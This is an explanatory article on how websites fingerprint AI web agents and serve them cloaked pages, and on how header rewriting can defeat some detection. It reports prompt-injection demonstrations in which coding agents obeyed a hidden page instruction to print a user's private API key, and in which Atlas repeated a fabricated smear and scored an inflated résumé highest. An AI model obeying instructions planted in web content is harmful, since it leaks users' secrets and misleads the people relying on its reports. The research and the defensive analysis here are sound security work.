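# Header normalisation, JavaScript fingerprinting and cloaking aimed at AI agents

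## How websites recognise automated visitors, and how cloaking targets AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks for a person. Many agents do part of that work on the web, where they read pages and then report back or act on what they found. Some fetch a page's text with a simple download program, while others operate a full browser, clicking and typing. Either way, an agent's visit tends to look different from a person's to the website's server. In agent-targeted cloaking, the site's operator uses this difference to send the agent a page that no human visitor sees.

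A developer can try to protect an agent from cloaking by disguising it with header normalisation. This means removing or rewriting the lines of text that a browser sends with each request, so that an automated browser's requests match those of an ordinary consumer browser. Site operators can counter this with JavaScript fingerprinting, in which scripts on the page run inside the visitor's browser and can examine it directly, even if the headers have been changed. The headers and the script results reach the server at different points in a page visit, so knowing the order of events makes both techniques easier to understand.

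### What a site can observe during one visit

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) sorts automated visitors by their underlying technology. The simplest are scrapers such as cURL, a command-line download tool, which retrieve a page's raw HTML but cannot run its scripts. Much AI traffic works this way, including GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it. Automated browsers are real browsers controlled by software through a framework such as Selenium, Puppeteer or Playwright. They often run in headless mode, without a visible window. Most web agents combine such a framework with a language model, which receives the page as a screenshot or as code and selects what to click next.

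Connecting to a website reveals an IP address. The operator can usually tell from it whether the visitor is on a home internet line or in a cloud data centre, where many agents run but few people browse. The large AI vendors also publish the address ranges of their fetchers.

The browser next sets up encryption, starting with an unencrypted message called the Client Hello, which lists the protocol versions, encryption methods and extensions it supports. The list and its order depend on the software library that produced them, so a Python script and a copy of Chrome send recognisably different messages. A tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code that an operator can compare with those of known software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) records a second pattern of this kind in the opening settings of HTTP/2, a protocol that carries page requests. Either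 kind of connection fingerprint only narrows down which software is connecting, since different programs can produce the same one. Even so, the operator has this information before the visitor requests a page, and can already close the connection.

The request then arrives with its headers. The visitor names its software in the User-Agent header, for example as a version of Chrome or as ChatGPT-User. Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome and Edge, also send Client Hints, which are newer headers containing the browser's brand, version and platform. Other headers give the preferred language and the formats the visitor will accept. The client supplies all of this text itself, and a developer can set it to anything.

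By now the server has the visitor's IP address, connection fingerprint and headers. Its first response is the operator's earliest chance to choose what content the visitor receives. The server can return the ordinary page, an error such as 403 ("forbidden"), a puzzle or a demand for payment. It can also return a different page at the same URL, with a status code that indicates success. A simple scraper's visit ends after this first response.

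The browser then runs the page's scripts. A script can read `navigator.webdriver`, a property that browsers set to true when automation software controls them. It can collect the screen size, fonts and plugins, and it can query the Client Hints values through a script interface and compare them with the headers. It can also have the browser draw a picture whose exact pixels depend on the graphics hardware. The script may then rewrite the page or send its findings to the server, which uses them to select what to send next. A site can therefore give every visitor the same first response and still show an agent different content a second later. Fayolle and colleagues had six web agents visit test sites that recorded connection, headers and browser properties together, and could tell all six apart from people and from one another.

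The last signals to arrive are clicks, scrolling and typing. In *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang and Vekaria recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The rhythm of typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the people. This evidence takes time to build up. Kang and colleagues found that network signals contribute most to identification early in a visit and that behaviour adds to them later. After three requests, their classifier could identify the visitor as a particular agent, a crawler or a person with an F1 score of just over 60% (F1 reflects both missed and mistaken identifications). An operator can wait for a more reliable identification before serving the content meant for agents.

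### From search engines to agents

Cloaking began as a way to cheat search engines. Google defines it as "presenting different content to users and search engines" with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Examples in its spam policy include showing search engines a page about travel destinations while showing people a page about discount drugs, and inserting keywords into a page only when the User-Agent belongs to a search engine. Sites that do this may rank lower in Google's results or be removed from them. Because the definition depends on intent, a newspaper with a paywall does not break the rule as long as Google sees the same full article that a subscriber sees.

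Users could notice the older kind of cloaking, which targeted search engines, because someone who searched for beaches and clicked on the result landed on a page selling discount drugs. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) point out in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that users lose this chance when an agent reads the page for them, because they see only its answer. Even if a user grows suspicious and opens the link the agent cited, their browser gets the ordinary page, and the agent just seems to have misread it.

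The agent also cannot easily notice that it has been served a different page, because it has only one copy and nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues sort differential treatment into several forms, and outright refusal is the only one the agent can perceive. A page with half its text removed looks like a short page, and one with different prices or an extra paragraph looks normal. Some of these differences are innocent. Many sites prepare a plain version for crawlers that cannot run scripts, and some serve decoy text to scrapers in self-defence.

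Attackers can only feed false content to a search engine's index, but a language model may also follow text on the page as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. For example, a line in the page's code might tell the model to drop its task and send the user's browsing history to another address. On an ordinary page, attackers have to hide such lines from human visitors, in white text or in comments. Cloaking makes this unnecessary, because human visitors never see the version served to the agent.

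### Two demonstrations

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) combines these techniques into a two-step attack. The server first checks whether the visitor is an agent, looking for automation artefacts (traces that controlling software leaves in a browser), known User-Agents and IP addresses, odd browser properties or unnatural behaviour. It then sends the harmless page to known security crawlers and to any visitor it hasn't identified as an agent. Agents get a malicious page, which may look identical to the harmless one but carry a hidden instruction, or may be entirely different. Once the agent has obeyed, the site can let it finish its original task, so that the user gets a plausible summary and no sign of trouble.

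To test this, Zychlinski built an internal website that showed people the documentation for a programming interface but told agents to authenticate first. The site asked for a secret key from the user's own machine, stored in an environment variable named `PRIVATE_API_KEY`, and gave the exact shell command to print it. After the agent complied, the site would provide the real documentation. Zychlinski tested the agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that can run commands on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

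This was a very small test: one site, one trick, one agent product and three models, with no count of repeated attempts and no comparison with the same demand on an uncloaked page. The models also date from 2025, and the result is weak evidence of how often current ones would comply. It does show that the attack can work from end to end. Zychlinski remarks on how suspicious the explicit command for the key looked, and a person would probably have balked at it, but only the agent was going to see that version of the page.

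Zychlinski's first suggested defence is for agents to vary their User-Agents, screen sizes and other properties to blend in with human traffic. Header normalisation is a partial form of this defence.

A website can sometimes recognise an AI agent from its User-Agent header alone, without running a script full of checks. The AI security company SPLX demonstrated this in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (October 2025), using a single server rule that sent a different page to any visitor whose User-Agent belonged to an AI system. The company invented a designer from Portland, Zerphina Quortane, and gave her a website. It showed human visitors a pleasant portfolio and AI visitors a profile of a "Notorious Product Saboteur" with failed projects and ethical violations. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, repeated the hostile version, and neither ChatGPT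 nor Perplexity, an AI search service, flagged the inconsistency.

In its second test, SPLX wrote a job advertisement and five fictional résumés, and set the server to give AI visitors an inflated version of one of them, Natalie Carter's. Atlas scored Carter at 88 out of 100, ten points ahead of the next candidate. When the same model read the résumés that people would see, Carter scored 26 and came last. The comparison is imperfect, because SPLX reports only one ranking for each condition and gave the model the honest résumés as local files instead of web pages. But the other four candidates received identical scores both times, which makes the inflated résumé the obvious cause. Cloaking is less risky for an applicant than lying on an ordinary résumé, because a recruiter who checks the page finds nothing untrue on it.

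### A magazine with a second edition for machines

Both of those sites were built for a test. A commercial case began on 28 July 2026, when *TIME* magazine started placing advertisements in pages that only AI agents receive. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the magazine had been converting its pages into markdown, a plain-text format that models read easily. Mobian, an advertising technology company, then added sponsored questions and answers for clients such as Ally Bank. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that an advertisement that persuades a person influences one person, while one that changes what ChatGPT repeats about a brand could influence all of ChatGPT.

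In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach (2026) describes fetching one health article repeatedly from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent. The site returned 303,235 bytes of HTML for Chrome and 13,409 bytes of markdown for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Google's crawler, Googlebot, got the human page. That article carried no advertisement, but the markdown copy of a list of the year's best inventions contained a full set of questions and answers about Ally Bank, labelled "sponsored content". The human version did not mention the bank.

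Two of the names that Schmalbach tried, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, got an error instead of a page, and Schmalbach concluded that *TIME* was choosing bot by bot. Kin Lane, who writes about web interfaces, had reached the same conclusion two days earlier and then found it was wrong. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) recounts sending the same User-Agent strings from a Python program instead of cURL. This time, both names received the markdown and the advertisements. The headers did not explain the difference, so Lane inferred by elimination that the connection fingerprint did. The server refused a client that called itself GPTBot when its encryption handshake looked like cURL's, but it accepted cURL under Chrome's name. This probably explains Schmalbach's errors too. On this explanation, the server checks the handshake and the User-Agent together, so testing a site with a single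 tool can give misleading results.

In Lane's sample of the machine edition, about a quarter of the pages carried an advertisement. On those pages, the sponsored block came before the journalism and made up between 41% and 70% of the text the crawler took in. *TIME* labels each block, though no rule requires it to. Lane doubts that the label helps much, because AI search systems commonly split pages into chunks and store them separately. A chunk from the middle of a long block would carry the bank's claims and *TIME*'s name but no disclosure.

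Perplexity, which licenses *TIME*'s content, announced that it had blocked the advertisements from its search index and warned publishers that "deceptive advertising like markdown ads" could lower their trust score, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'*. Mark Howard, *TIME*'s chief operating officer, rejected the charge in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), calling the format the "most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to a crawler. Howard has a point that the label informs the agent, but the agent's user may hear a bank's description of itself with no indication that the bank paid for it.

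Google's rules offer little help here. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that the company's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI as well as search rankings. But the penalty is a lower ranking in Google's own results, and Google's crawler gets the same *TIME* page as everyone else.

### How common differential treatment is

Chen, Chen and Karray set out to measure the scale of the practice on the most popular websites, which one magazine and two staged demonstrations cannot show. They took the top 10,000 domains from the Tranco ranking of October 2026, discarded those that returned no usable page to Chrome, and merged duplicates, which left 4,705 distinct sites. They fetched each site's home page and up to two inner pages under sixteen names: Chrome, Firefox, the fetchers and crawlers of the main AI companies, two search crawlers, several generic automation tools and a made-up research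 bot.

To isolate the effect of the name given in the User-Agent, the researchers sent every request in the main sweep from the same university network and through the same client, which reproduced Chrome's connection fingerprint and ordinary headers. Only the User-Agent changed, except for one client that asked for markdown, where the list of accepted formats changed too. Pages also change by themselves between fetches, so the researchers fetched each page three times as Chrome and counted a difference only when it exceeded that variation.

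| Declared name | Sites that refused it (%) | Sites that altered the page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, fetched again | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| Googlebot | 21.6 | 5.3 |
| GPTBot | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8 | 4.1 |

Refusal is by far the more common treatment. About one site in five turned away a visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User, compared with one in eighteen for the unknown bot. Sites refused a client that falsely called itself Googlebot just as often, and generic automation tools about as often. Much of this reflects suspicion of clients that use well-known automated names without proof, more than hostility to AI. Most of the refusals disappear when the same client calls itself Chrome, and Anthropic's own fetcher, working from a published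 address, receives most of the pages that sites refused to its imitation.

Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect other people's websites, serve 49% of the sites and account for 75% of the refusals. A site can list unwelcome crawlers in a file named robots.txt, but 88% of the refusals of on-demand fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude those fetchers.

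Altered content is rarer, and the gap between AI names and other bots nearly disappears. ChatGPT-User got a different page on 4.6% of sites and the unknown bot on 2.9%. Across all the AI names, the rate was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher than for the unknown bot. Many of the altered pages are shorter or differently built versions that sites send to anything that does not look like a browser.

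The researchers then searched for text that was addressed to AI systems and never sent to browsers. A language model flagged candidates on 177 sites, mostly block notices and sign-in prompts. People reviewed them by hand and were left with four sites, none of which contained an attempt to steal anything. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and a third opened its documentation with a preamble for AI readers. The fourth was a major news publisher whose pages for agents carried sponsored copy from a bank, and Chen and colleagues match this case to the incident Schmalbach reported.

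Far more sites address AI models openly. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% publish llms.txt, a public file meant for language models. On about 70 sites, besides describing the content, the file includes instructions on how to portray the company or which of its products to recommend.

### What altered pages do to answers

To test whether altered or refused pages would change the answers users receive, the researchers gave 331 altered pages and 38 refused ones to six openly available models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote a three-sentence summary and answered a question about what the site offered, once using the agent's copy and once using a browser's. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information from the two sets of responses. Two browser copies of the same page produced such a difference up to 25% of the time, so the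 researchers subtracted that baseline.

Refusals changed the models' answers the most. When the models received only a block notice, the share of pages on which their answers differed materially was 83 to 100 percentage points above the baseline. The excess was 61 to 78 points where the site had removed part of the text, and 31 to 60 points where it had replaced text. A second judge from another company agreed with the first on 88% of the comparisons. These figures cover pages on which the researchers had already found a difference, so they measure how much an alteration matters once it occurs. They include any material difference, whether it deceived the user or only left something out.

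The open instructions in llms.txt had a milder effect. 56.9% of answers agreed with a site's instruction when it was in place, compared with 50.0% when it was removed.

### The cloaking that such a sweep would miss

Finding only four sites out of 4,705 is reassuring, but the sample consists of popular sites, which have reputations to lose, so the result shouldn't be given too much weight. A second sample reached down to the millionth place in the ranking and yielded 2,047 usable sites, but an attacker's page can turn up in an agent's search results without appearing in any such ranking.

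The method also tests only one kind of trigger, the client's declared name. Chen and colleagues list four kinds of signal that a site can act on: the declared name and headers, the network address, the technical fingerprint of the connection and browser, and behaviour over time. The client in the main sweep did not run JavaScript, so a site that relies on a script to detect automated browsers would have sent its harmless page every time. The team did run real browsers on a subsample of 2,000 sites, but they compared an automated browser that called itself ChatGPT-User with the same automated browser under Chrome's name. A site that recognises automation through scripts would have treated both alike, so the comparison would not have revealed the cloaking.

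A careful attacker could narrow the trigger further, to agents that run a particular model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) examines how a page can identify the model behind an agent from the agent's actions, and notes that the site can withhold its prompt injection until it has identified the model. A crawler that runs a different model, or none, would never receive the malicious text.

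## What changing the headers achieves

Most cloaking that researchers have documented is cruder than an attack tuned to one model. SPLX's test site and *TIME*'s server both served the page meant for humans to clients that identified themselves as Chrome. Header normalisation is meant to get that page from every site. How often it works depends on which headers a site checks and what else it checks.

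### What the headers contain

Chrome's User-Agent used to include the browser's exact version and details of the device. Google has since reduced it to a fixed pattern, described in http.dev's *Sec-CH-UA*. On desktop, only the platform and the major version vary, so version 143 appears as `Chrome/143.0.0.0`. Headless Chromium doesn't follow this pattern. When Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) ran it through the Playwright framework with default settings for *Detecting Bot Detection*, its User-Agent contained the word `HeadlessChrome` and the full build number, 143.0.7499.4. A server can identify such a visitor with a simple text search.

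Client Hints repeat some of this information in a more structured form. Chrome sends three of them by default: a list of browser brands with their major versions (`Sec-CH-UA`), the operating system, and whether the device is mobile. In an example from Chrome for Developers' *Improving user privacy and developer experience with User-Agent Client Hints*, ordinary Chrome lists "Chromium" and "Google Chrome" among its brands. Headless Chromium lists `HeadlessChrome`, so its default settings identify it as headless in two headers. Firefox and Safari do not send Client Hints, according to WebDX's *User agent client hints*.

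The Accept-Language header lists the languages the user prefers. The Sec-Fetch headers describe the request: how it began, what the browser will use the response for, how the requesting page relates to the site, and whether a person's action started it. When somebody clicks a link, the browser marks the request as a navigation that will load a document. If the new page contains a picture, the browser marks the request for it as an image load from within a page. Because these values change from one request to the next, a developer cannot copy one set of headers from a real browser and reuse it for every request. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had Sec-Fetch values that they consider impossible in a real browser.

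The same study recorded the other headers of six agents, and most were easy to recognise. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI listed `HeadlessChrome` in their Client Hints every time and never sent Accept-Language. AutoGen, an open-source framework, listed `HeadlessChrome` in 93% of requests and sent Accept-Language in only 3%. Browser Use always sent Accept-Language and did not list `HeadlessChrome` in its Client Hints, but its User-Agent usually still contained the name. Skyvern's headers were the closest to those of a person's browser, with an ordinary Chrome name and Accept-Language on every request.

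### Removing a header or rewriting it

Removing a header eliminates a suspicious value, but the header's absence can also look suspicious. A client that claims to be Chrome but doesn't send `Sec-CH-UA` is unusual, because the real Chrome sends that header by default on encrypted connections. The same absence would be normal for a client claiming to be Firefox. Some detection tools record the set of headers. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) describes one, JA4H, whose fingerprint depends on which headers a client sends, their order and some of their values, so removing a header changes the fingerprint.

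Kang and colleagues also report that all six agents changed the order of their headers on nearly every page load. This may be an artefact of the logging software, because several of these agents run Chromium, which normally keeps a stable order. If the variation is real, header order would be a powerful signal.

Rewriting avoids the gap as long as the new value fits everything else the site can check. Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler for language models, replaces its User-Agent with a default one that contains an older version number. Fayolle and colleagues noticed the substitution because the script interface to Client Hints returned a different version. Scripts can also find the headless brand through that interface, in `navigator.userAgentData.brands`, which is where Chromium's own test code looks it up. Changing only the outgoing header does not alter that list. Zychlinski's proposal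 to vary User-Agents randomly carries the same risk, since every new value has to agree with the rest of the browser.

Ready-made disguises can even backfire. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changes the User-Agent, adds a made-up referring page and overrides several browser properties. Fayolle and colleagues tried it on test sites with different protections. The plain version passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which both assess visitors largely in the background, but the stealth version failed both. In one case the stealth version did better, getting past Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings, which had stopped the plain version. The stealth mode changes more than headers, so these results do not isolate the effect of the headers.

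People who alter their own browsers can have similar problems. Cloudflare's *How Challenges work* warns that the company's challenges do not support browser extensions that modify the User-Agent.

The same tests included a site with a simple User-Agent filter, built from a published list of bot names. The filter stopped only one of the twelve tools, the scraper Scrapy. Even the download programs cURL and wget got through under their own names, because the list did not contain them. The web agents mostly used browser names already, and normalisation would not have helped them against this filter. Popular websites tend to have stricter protection.

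### An experiment on 10,000 sites

Gundelach and colleagues surveyed 81 papers that relied on automated browsers and found that 83% did not discuss blocking. To measure how many websites such research misses, they visited the home pages of the 10,000 most popular domains in late February and early March 2026. They used Chromium and Firefox, each in headless mode and with a visible window.

Playwright controlled the browser in all four conditions, and every visit came from a data centre in Nuremberg. The four visits to a given site used the same IP address and took place close together in time, so differences between them should come from the browser, not from the network or the day. The researchers counted a visit as blocked when the server returned status code 403 (forbidden), 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable).

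| Browser | Mode | Sites that loaded (%) | Sites that blocked it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Headless | 55.5 | 15.2 |
| Chromium | Visible window | 64.4 | 7.2 |
| Firefox | Headless | 64.6 | 6.8 |
| Firefox | Visible window | 64.6 | 6.8 |

Most of the other visits failed for technical reasons, such as domains with no working website. Blocking depended heavily on which company delivered the site. On Cloudflare's network, 37% of sites blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26% on Akamai's and between 5% and 16% on each of the other large providers' networks.

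Headless mode made almost no difference to Firefox, so it cannot by itself explain why so many sites blocked headless Chromium. Among the sites that responded to Chromium in both modes, 772 blocked only the headless version and 14 blocked only the version with a window. For Firefox, the corresponding numbers were 15 and 12. The most obvious possible cause was the name `HeadlessChrome`, which Firefox would not be expected to send.

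The researchers tested this on 3 March by revisiting the 798 sites that had returned a 403 to headless Chromium but to none of the other browsers. They rewrote the two headers that contained the headless name to match those of Chromium with a window. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) now returned a success code and 194 (25%) still refused.

This 75% is a share of the sites that had accepted the other three browsers. In total, 1,521 sites refused headless Chromium, so the 590 recovered sites make up about 39% of them. If the remaining refusals stayed the same, the new headers would lower headless Chromium's block rate from 15.2% to about 9.3%.

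Chromium with a window had no trace of headless mode in its headers, yet 7.2% of sites still blocked it. Some of them probably did so because of the data centre's IP address. Of the 1,554 sites that blocked at least one of the four browsers, 18% blocked every browser that got a response. Gundelach and colleagues attribute this to possible restrictions by country or network, or to faulty servers.

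### What the experiment leaves open

Some sites might have let the browser in on the second visit even with its original headers. Gundelach and colleagues do not report a parallel visit with those headers to rule this out. But other figures suggest that sites rarely change their response in this way. If sites often refused visitors at random, many more than 14 would have blocked Chromium only when it had a window. Chen and colleagues also fetched pages again four to five days after those pages had refused a client with an AI name, and 98.6% of the refusals recurred. The header changes therefore very likely caused most of the improvement.

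The definition of success is a bigger problem for anyone worried about cloaking. Gundelach and colleagues counted any status code in the 200s as a success and did not compare page content. A site that recognised the browser by other means and sent it an altered page would count among the 590 successes. The researchers acknowledge that altered content was outside the study's scope.

Chen and colleagues did compare the text. In their main sweep, a client with the `HeadlessChrome` User-Agent received an altered page on 2.0% of sites, against a background error of 0.9%. Subtracting that error leaves about one site in a hundred where the headless name by itself changed the content. For ChatGPT-User, the figure is nearly four in a hundred. Rewriting the name should restore the ordinary page on these sites, because the clients being compared differed only in name.

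The 194 sites that still refused the browser are harder to interpret. Gundelach and colleagues suggest that these sites use deeper detection, such as script fingerprinting, behavioural analysis or connection fingerprints. They note that scripts on most of the originally blocked sites query the browser's Client Hints interface. But a site can collect this information without acting on it, and if a server refuses the first request, the site's scripts have usually not run yet.

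Cloudflare's *JavaScript Detections* explains that a new visitor's first request generally comes without a result from the company's background script test, because Cloudflare has to deliver one page before it can insert the script. The company tells site owners never to use the result in a rule for first requests. Behaviour is even less likely to explain how a site responds to a first request, since the visitor has had no chance to click or scroll by then.

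A server that uses a challenge page answers the first request with scripts that test the browser before letting it through. The scripts affect whether the visitor gets any further, but they run only after the server has chosen to issue the challenge. The study counts a challenge as a block if it arrives with a 403 code.

The connection fingerprint and the IP address are available at the first request, so they are better candidates. The address alone cannot explain the result, because Chromium with a window had reached the same sites from the same data centre, although the second round may have used an address with a different reputation. The experiment does not show which signal kept the 194 sites closed, so the 25% does not measure the share of sites that rely on script fingerprinting.

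### The effects of name, client and network

Chen and colleagues separated these influences by varying them independently. They visited their subsample of 2,000 sites under several names with three clients: the HTTP client from the main sweep, headless Chromium, and full Chromium with a virtual display. They also repeated part of the test from a home internet line and from a data centre in Australia.

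The stand-in for a person was full Chromium, identified as Chrome and running on the university's network. Software also operated this browser, so the comparison is not with real human visits. All the combinations worked on 1,028 sites. The table gives the share of these sites that served the stand-in but refused another client on the same network.

| Client | Name in the User-Agent | Sites that refused it (%) |
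|---|---|---|
| HTTP client without scripts | Chrome | 10.4 |
| Headless Chromium | Chrome | 12.9 |
| Full Chromium | Perplexity-User | 16.6 |
| Full Chromium | ChatGPT-User | 19.3 |
| Full Chromium | GPTBot | 24.8 |

Even a full browser lost access to between a sixth and a quarter of the sites when it used an AI name. More than one site in ten still refused a client that used Chrome's name but was not a full browser.

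The researchers also calculated what an agent would gain by changing its name, a quantity that they call the spoofing dividend. It is a conditional probability, with the client and the network held constant:

D = P(the site admits the client as Chrome | the site refuses it under an AI name)

For the HTTP client, D was 61% on the university network and 69% on the home line. Gundelach and colleagues found a similar figure, 75%, for the headless name, also among sites that accepted a comparable browser. Chen and colleagues present the dividend as what a client loses by identifying itself honestly, not as advice to impersonate browsers, which some site operators strongly oppose.

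A statistical model estimates how much the name, the client software and the network each change the probability of refusal on average, allowing for differences between sites and between the companies that protect them. Compared with Chrome's name, an AI name raised the probability by 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points, and an unknown bot's name raised it by 3.0. Using headless Chromium instead of the full browser added 4.4 points, and using the HTTP client added 3.3. Moving from the university network to the home line lowered the probability by 3.3 points. For an agent that declares itself, the name has the largest average effect.

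The network's effect may be larger than this suggests. In the main comparison of names, sites refused ChatGPT-User less often from the Australian data centre (11.9%) than from the university (21.2%), but this doesn't show that sites are more lenient towards data centres. The researchers left out any site that refused Chrome from a given location, which would exclude the sites most hostile to data-centre traffic. The rates also cover different sets of pages.

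How much a new name helps also depends on which company's rules the site uses. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the unknown bot. This suggests that the rules block a list of names, so any client that drops a listed name would get past them, whether or not it looks like Chrome. Among sites behind Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot. Dropping the AI name would help much less there, because the rules seem to catch unfamiliar automated visitors in general.

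The test clients sent Chrome's usual navigation headers but no Client Hints, which makes the remaining refusals harder to attribute. The missing hints may have contributed to some refusals of the HTTP client and headless Chromium, but they cannot have been sufficient by themselves, because the stand-in for a person also lacked them and still got the page. Any site that refuses every copy of Chrome without Client Hints would have refused the stand-in too and dropped out of the comparison. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents whose developers rewrite every header correctly.

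### The signals that headers do not change

A site could still use other evidence to detect an agent with perfect headers. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people, automated browsers and web agents apart using only IP information and the connection's encryption fingerprint. It was correct in 81% of cases and made no mistakes on agents that ran in the cloud. Its errors came from agents that ran on the researchers' own computers, which shared a network with the human visits and often had the same connection fingerprints. A cloud service is therefore likely to gain less from header normalisation than a program on somebody's laptop. However, a classifier trained on a few networks would probably be less accurate on the open web.

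Kang and colleagues came close to simulating perfect normalisation by retraining their classifier without the User-Agent, the Client Hints, the order of the headers and several features of the connection. The F1 score of the version that used only headers fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74, because the remaining headers still differed between visitors. The version that also used timing, connection and behaviour still identified all six agents and the people without error. This shows that enough information remained in that setting, but the test used thirty sessions per agent on a single test site, and an ordinary website may not match its accuracy.

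If a cloaked site identifies agents only by the User-Agent or Client Hints, an agent with correctly rewritten headers will receive the page shown to humans. Rewriting the headers does not change the agent's IP address, connection fingerprint, behaviour or the browser properties that a script can read, such as `navigator.webdriver`, so a site that checks these can still identify it.

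## How scripts on the page identify an automated browser

A script on the page runs inside the browser, so it can collect evidence that headers do not contain. It can read the browser's properties, call and time its functions, and compare the results with those of an ordinary browser.

The browser gives every page a set of objects. `navigator` describes the browser, `window` holds the page's global functions and variables, and `document` represents the page. These objects expose thousands of values, most of which are the same whether a person or a program is in control, so anyone writing a detector first has to find the ones that differ.

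Jonker, Krumnow and Vlot (2019), in *Fingerprint surface-based detection of web bot detectors*, looked for properties that identify automated browsers by comparing them with ordinary browsers that use the same engine. This excludes differences between engines, such as those between Chrome and Firefox, so the remaining differences come from the automation. They found unique identifying properties in the vast majority of the 14 tools they examined.

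In *FP-CRAWLERS* (2020), Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues reverse-engineered scripts from four unnamed companies, which supplied over 90% of the fingerprinting scripts on the crawler-blocking sites in their sample. These scripts combined several types of test.

### The property that declares automation

The simplest test is to read `navigator.webdriver`, a property defined in W3C's *WebDriver*. This web standard lets a separate program control a browser, mainly so that developers can test their own sites. Shekyan's *Intent to Implement & Ship* (2017) proposed adding the property to Chrome because developers were already inferring automation in "various non-obvious ways" and needed a standard signal.

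The `navigator.webdriver` property has been available across browsers since May 2018, according to MDN's *Navigator* reference page. Chrome sets it to true in headless mode or when a program starts the browser with automation enabled, and Firefox sets it to true when its remote-control component is on.

The standard relies on the browser's cooperation, and whoever controls the browser can change the property's value. Mozilla's *Bug 1169290*, which records the change that added the property to Firefox, warns that the property is not a "fool-proof" way to detect automation. It is meant to let a page run different code during an automated visit.

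Some automation software now changes the `navigator.webdriver` property by default. DataDome's *How Browser Vendors Are Quietly Making Automation Harder to Detect* reports that since June 2025, Playwright has set it to false when an AI agent drives the browser. It is still true in ordinary Playwright tests, so a site that relied on this property alone could detect a routine software test and miss an AI agent. A value of true is strong evidence of automation, but false is only weak evidence that the visitor is a person. DataDome sells bot detection and has a commercial interest in portraying simple checks as inadequate, but other developers can check its specific claim about Playwright.

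### Objects left by automation tools

Automation tools often add their own objects to a page. Selenium, for example, has added properties such as `__selenium_unwrapped` to `document`, and PhantomJS, a headless browser unmaintained since 2018, adds `callPhantom` to `window`. Ordinary browsers have neither, so a browser that has one is almost certainly automated. Their absence is only weak evidence that a browser isn't automated, because the names change between versions and a developer can remove the objects.

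Jonker and colleagues examined a site protected by Distil Networks, a bot-detection company. Distil's script recorded clicks and mouse movements and collected many browser properties. It also looked for an object that ChromeDriver, the program through which Selenium controls Chrome, adds to the page. The site detected the standard ChromeDriver from the second visit onwards. When the researchers changed only the object's name, they made 30 visits without being detected. Detection therefore seems to have depended on this object's name, despite the other data the script collected.

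Some scripts check for one particular tool. *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability* (Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch, 2022) reports 356 sites with scripts that read properties unique to OpenWPM, a framework that privacy researchers use to visit websites with an automated Firefox. On 331 of them, the script came from a domain belonging to CHEQ, a company that fights advertising fraud. An AI agent that adds distinctive objects to pages could be just as easy to identify.

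Software control can also change a browser's behaviour without adding an object. Playwright and Puppeteer usually control Chrome through its developer-tools connection, which used to change how the browser handled error objects. A script could trigger and observe this change. DataDome reports that Google altered Chrome's JavaScript engine in May 2025 so that this no longer happens. The test stopped working on every updated Chromium browser, and bot operators didn't have to do anything.

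### Headless browsers and virtual machines

A headless browser has no screen to draw on, so some features that depend on one may be missing or behave oddly. When an image fails to load, ordinary Chrome shows a small placeholder, but early versions of headless Chrome showed nothing. One script that Vastel and colleagues analysed therefore requested a nonexistent image and measured the space it took up. Another test requested the browser's permission settings in two ways, because headless Chrome gave conflicting results. The scripts also checked screen and window sizes, supported audio and video formats, and touch support, which headless Chrome simulated even on computers without a touchscreen.

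These faults date from 2018 or earlier. Krumnow and colleagues ran OpenWPM in several ways, compared it with an ordinary copy of the same Firefox version, and found that the problem goes beyond these faults.

| How OpenWPM ran | Signs that set it apart from ordinary Firefox |
|---|---|
| Normal window | `navigator.webdriver` was true; the window had a standard size and a predictable position |
| Headless | The signs above; more than 2,000 properties were missing because the browser had no 3D graphics interface |
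| Virtual display | `navigator.webdriver` was true; software did the work of a graphics card; the screen had no space reserved for a menu bar |
| Docker container | `navigator.webdriver` was true; the graphics vendor was "VMware, Inc."; only one font was available; the time zone was missing |

A Docker container is an isolated software environment, often used on cloud servers. One of the commercial scripts in Vastel's study also tested for virtual machines by timing certain operations, because virtual hardware changes their relative speed.

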